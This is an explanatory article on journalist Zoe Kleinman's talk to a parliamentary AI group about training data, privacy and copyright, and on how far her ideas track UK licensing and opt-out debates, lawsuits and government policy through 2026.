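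Kleinman's meeting was recorded less formally than a Lords committee hearing. When a Lords committee questioned two cabinet ministers, Liz Kendall and Lisa Nandy, about AI and copyright, UK Parliament published an official transcript that lists the nine peers present, numbers every question and notes that the session was "taken in public and webcast". The group's secretariat, an outside organisation called the Big Innovation Centre, wrote up Kleinman's meeting and acknowledges that it left some points out.

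The mistake is easy to make because APPG AI calls its speakers "evidence givers" and its write-up a "parliamentary brief", and describes itself as the permanent, authoritative voice on AI within Parliament.

Kleinman began by saying that she was not speaking for the BBC. The disclaimer was worth making because the BBC owns an enormous archive and so has a stake in whether AI companies must pay for the material they use. She still had to observe due impartiality, and the dispute over AI and copyright was one of the most controversial in technology policy.

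### Mammograms and a poem

Kleinman started from the old computing rule "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that an AI tool is only as good as the data its developers train it on. She said the breast-screening software she had seen in Aberdeen worked because it had learnt from many thousands of anonymised mammograms. She then read out a short rhyming poem about AI and privacy that ChatGPT had written in the style of Wendy Cope, an English poet known for her comic verse. Kleinman thought it worse than Cope but "not bad", and put this down to training on Cope's work.

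She then raised problems with both examples. She said the Aberdeen tool had given many false alarms because patient privacy had kept it from using the women's medical histories. An American company had since bought the developer "along with all of its data". Kleinman also doubted that anyone had asked Cope for permission, and she thought legislation needed to play a role here.

In the medical example, anonymised scans were enough to train the software, but it lacked the history of the particular woman whose scan it was checking. A hospital already shares that history with the staff who treat her. Giving the software the same access raises questions of confidentiality and security, but these have little to do with the data that developers collect for training.

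Kleinman inferred from the poem that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on Cope's work. That is likely, but a passable imitation does not prove it. Copyright also protects a writer's words but not her style, so any legal complaint Cope has would be about the copies a developer made of her poems during training, however good or bad the imitation was.

Kleinman mainly argued that present data law is poorly suited to AI. She thought some principles still held, such as anonymising data and limiting which of a developer's staff can see it. But she pointed out that a developer cannot readily erase data after training on it, that no rule sets how long the data may be used, and that companies reveal little about where it goes. She said that most owners of AI systems did not want to "open the hood", and that she had asked.

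Works are hard to erase from a model because of how training works. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a model does not store texts and images as a database does. Instead, each of the billions of works used in training slightly adjusts the model's weights. Deleting the original file leaves those adjustments in place, and the surest way to remove them is to retrain the model without it. Some works survive almost whole, usually because they appeared many times in the training data. A Munich court held that song lyrics in the output of an OpenAI model were evidence that the model had memorised them.

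Kleinman used the word "data" for two things that the law treats separately. A mammogram is personal data, and the patient's interest is in privacy. Cope published her poems for anyone to read, so her interest is in control and payment. Royalties would not make up for a leak of the patient's records, while a poet would not want anonymity. Most of the remedies Kleinman went on to list therefore suit one case much better than the other.

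### Five options

She offered the meeting "a few possibilities that I think we should explore", without ranking them.

**Use by default, with an opt-out.** Developers could use data unless its owner objected. Kleinman said that this was roughly what the government's copyright consultation proposed, that it would help innovation and that the creative industries strongly opposed it. She called the consultation "current", but it had closed 13 days earlier. It also covered only copyright works, while her wording covered all data, which would include medical records.

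Her point about erasure counts against this option. A poet who hears about the opt-out a year after a company has trained its model is too late to keep their work out of that model. OpenAI told the consultation that it feared the reverse problem, that lawyers would have to check before every training run whether owners had newly withdrawn their work.

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI products by how serious their risks are, and Kleinman suggested that data law could do something similar. She observed that a tool can diagnose cancer without being able to write poetry. Grading rules by purpose works well for software with a single job but badly for a general-purpose model, because the developer collects the data before anyone knows whether a customer will use the model for medical research or greetings cards.

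Kleinman expected synthetic data, which AI systems generate to train other AI systems, to solve the problem eventually. But she added that people still gather some of the data used in the process and probably have to check the results for accuracy and bias. Synthetic scans could spare patients some loss of privacy, but synthetic verse from a model trained on Cope's poems would still raise the question of her consent.

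**Binding international agreement.** In February 2025 Britain declined to sign the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris, citing national security. Kleinman took this as a sign that common data standards were more necessary than ever and harder than ever to agree. She thought everyone was a little tired of voluntary codes, and that cooperation would work only if it was "both decisive and binding". Since Britain would not sign even the non-binding Paris declaration, a treaty on training data looks a long way off.

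Under a licensing system, developers would pay data owners through agreements a little like those for music streaming, and legislation would set the terms. Kleinman called this the most popular solution she had come across and mentioned no drawbacks.

It is difficult to measure what one poem contributed to an AI model, whereas a streaming service can count how often people play a song. Companies can still divide the money by an agreed rule, and Getty Images, which licenses photographs, told the consultation that all its licensed content receives a share of the fees. Getting a deal at all is a harder problem. The impact assessment published with the UK Government's report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that most reported deals were between large rights holders and large developers. However, the Independent Publishers' Guild, which represents a trade of mostly small firms,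 said that 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were discussing it.

An opt-out also weakens owners' position in licensing, because a seller's bargaining power comes from being able to refuse, and owners who do nothing are treated as having agreed. The UK Government says that if most owners opted out, developers would need licences much as they do now. If few did, because the process was difficult or because copies of their work were on other people's websites, it says anyone trying to sell a licence would be "competing with free", as rights holders put it. Individual writers and small companies would probably fare worst, since they have the least time and technical help.

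The two options are therefore compatible only if opting out is easy. But several AI developers predicted that if it were easy, so many owners would opt out that the default right would hardly matter. It is hard to design an opt-out that gives both sides much of what they want.

A British licensing law could do only a limited amount alone, because copyright law applies where the copying happens. The UK Government knew of no leading general-purpose model trained in a British data centre. A developer in California can rely on American law and then offer the finished model to customers in Britain. Parliament could require imported models to meet British rules, but ministers feared that some companies would delay their products or leave the market. Licensing therefore depends heavily on international agreement, which Kleinman had just described as harder than ever to reach.

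### What she advocated

The secretariat's summary makes her sound more committed than she was. According to APPG AI, Kleinman "advocated for innovative approaches to data use", including the opt-out and risk-based rules. In the transcript, she only put these forward for discussion, and when she raised the opt-out she also mentioned the opposition to it, which the summary omits. The summary also describes her as "proposing" a licensing model that she had presented as other people's favourite.

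The difference matters for a BBC journalist. The opt-out was then the government's preferred policy, and endorsing it two weeks after the consultation closed would have meant taking sides in an unresolved dispute, whereas telling parliamentarians what the choices are and who objects to them is ordinary reporting.

In places, however, she took a position. She introduced one passage as "my advice to you all", called for "solid legislation" and said that international cooperation had to be binding, so on these points the secretariat's statement that she "called for updated legislation" is fair. Her kinder treatment of licensing also suggests a preference, though she never stated one. None of this favours a party or a company, and both the creative industries and AI developers said they wanted clearer law. But she still went further than her usual on-air role of explaining what others propose.

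She closed with the claim most open to challenge, that good legislation would make people feel protected, improve the data and the models, and make Britain attractive to AI companies. Many developers told the government that the kind of law rights holders wanted would make Britain less attractive to them. The effect on AI companies depends on what the legislation contains, and she had not chosen between options that would have opposing effects.

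The next speaker, Oliver Patel of AstraZeneca, used her Aberdeen example to argue that such cases showed an ethical duty to look at using AI for earlier diagnosis. He said the risks of not adopting AI were greater than those of adopting it.

### The proposals since then

The UK government received 11,520 responses to its consultation. It reports that 3% supported the opt-out, while 81% wanted developers to obtain licences in all cases. These figures don't measure general public opinion, because most responses came from the creative sector and many people had copied or adapted template letters. Some AI companies also disliked the plan, because they wanted a broad right to use published work with no opt-out.

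Earlier in March 2026, the House of Lords had recommended putting licensing first, with mandatory transparency about training data and no new exception for commercial use, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Government Report on Copyright and AI Concludes More Evidence Is Needed*. But on 18 March Kendall, the technology secretary, announced that the government "no longer has a preferred option", according to UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026). The government would not intervene in the licensing market for now, nor would it change copyright law for models trained abroad.

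Kendall promised further work instead. The government would consult in the summer on digital replicas (AI imitations of a person's face or voice). A taskforce on labelling AI-generated material would report in the autumn. She also announced a review of how creators can control their work online and a working group on licensing for small and independent creators. A pilot of the Creative Content Exchange, a planned marketplace for digitised cultural material, had already begun with a group of public institutions. The exchange is the closest of these measures to the licensing model that Kleinman described, though it is not a law.

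The secrecy she complained about remains unresolved. More than 10,000 people signed Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which asks for a legal duty on AI companies to disclose the copyright works they train on. The government replied on 27 August 2026 that it was still considering what developers could reasonably provide, and would not change copyright law unless confident the changes were workable.

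In a letter of 13 October, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the culture committee, asked which minister now led on AI and copyright after a reorganisation of departments. She also asked when the consultation on digital replicas, due that summer, would begin. On AI regulation more generally, Narayan (2026), the minister for artificial intelligence, had written in September only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

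The courts may settle part of the question sooner. Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. The High Court ruled that a model trained abroad could in principle be an infringing copy, but Getty lost on this point because the judge found that Stable Diffusion did not contain copies of its pictures. Getty's appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, but a ruling will leave plenty for Parliament to decide, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* suggests.
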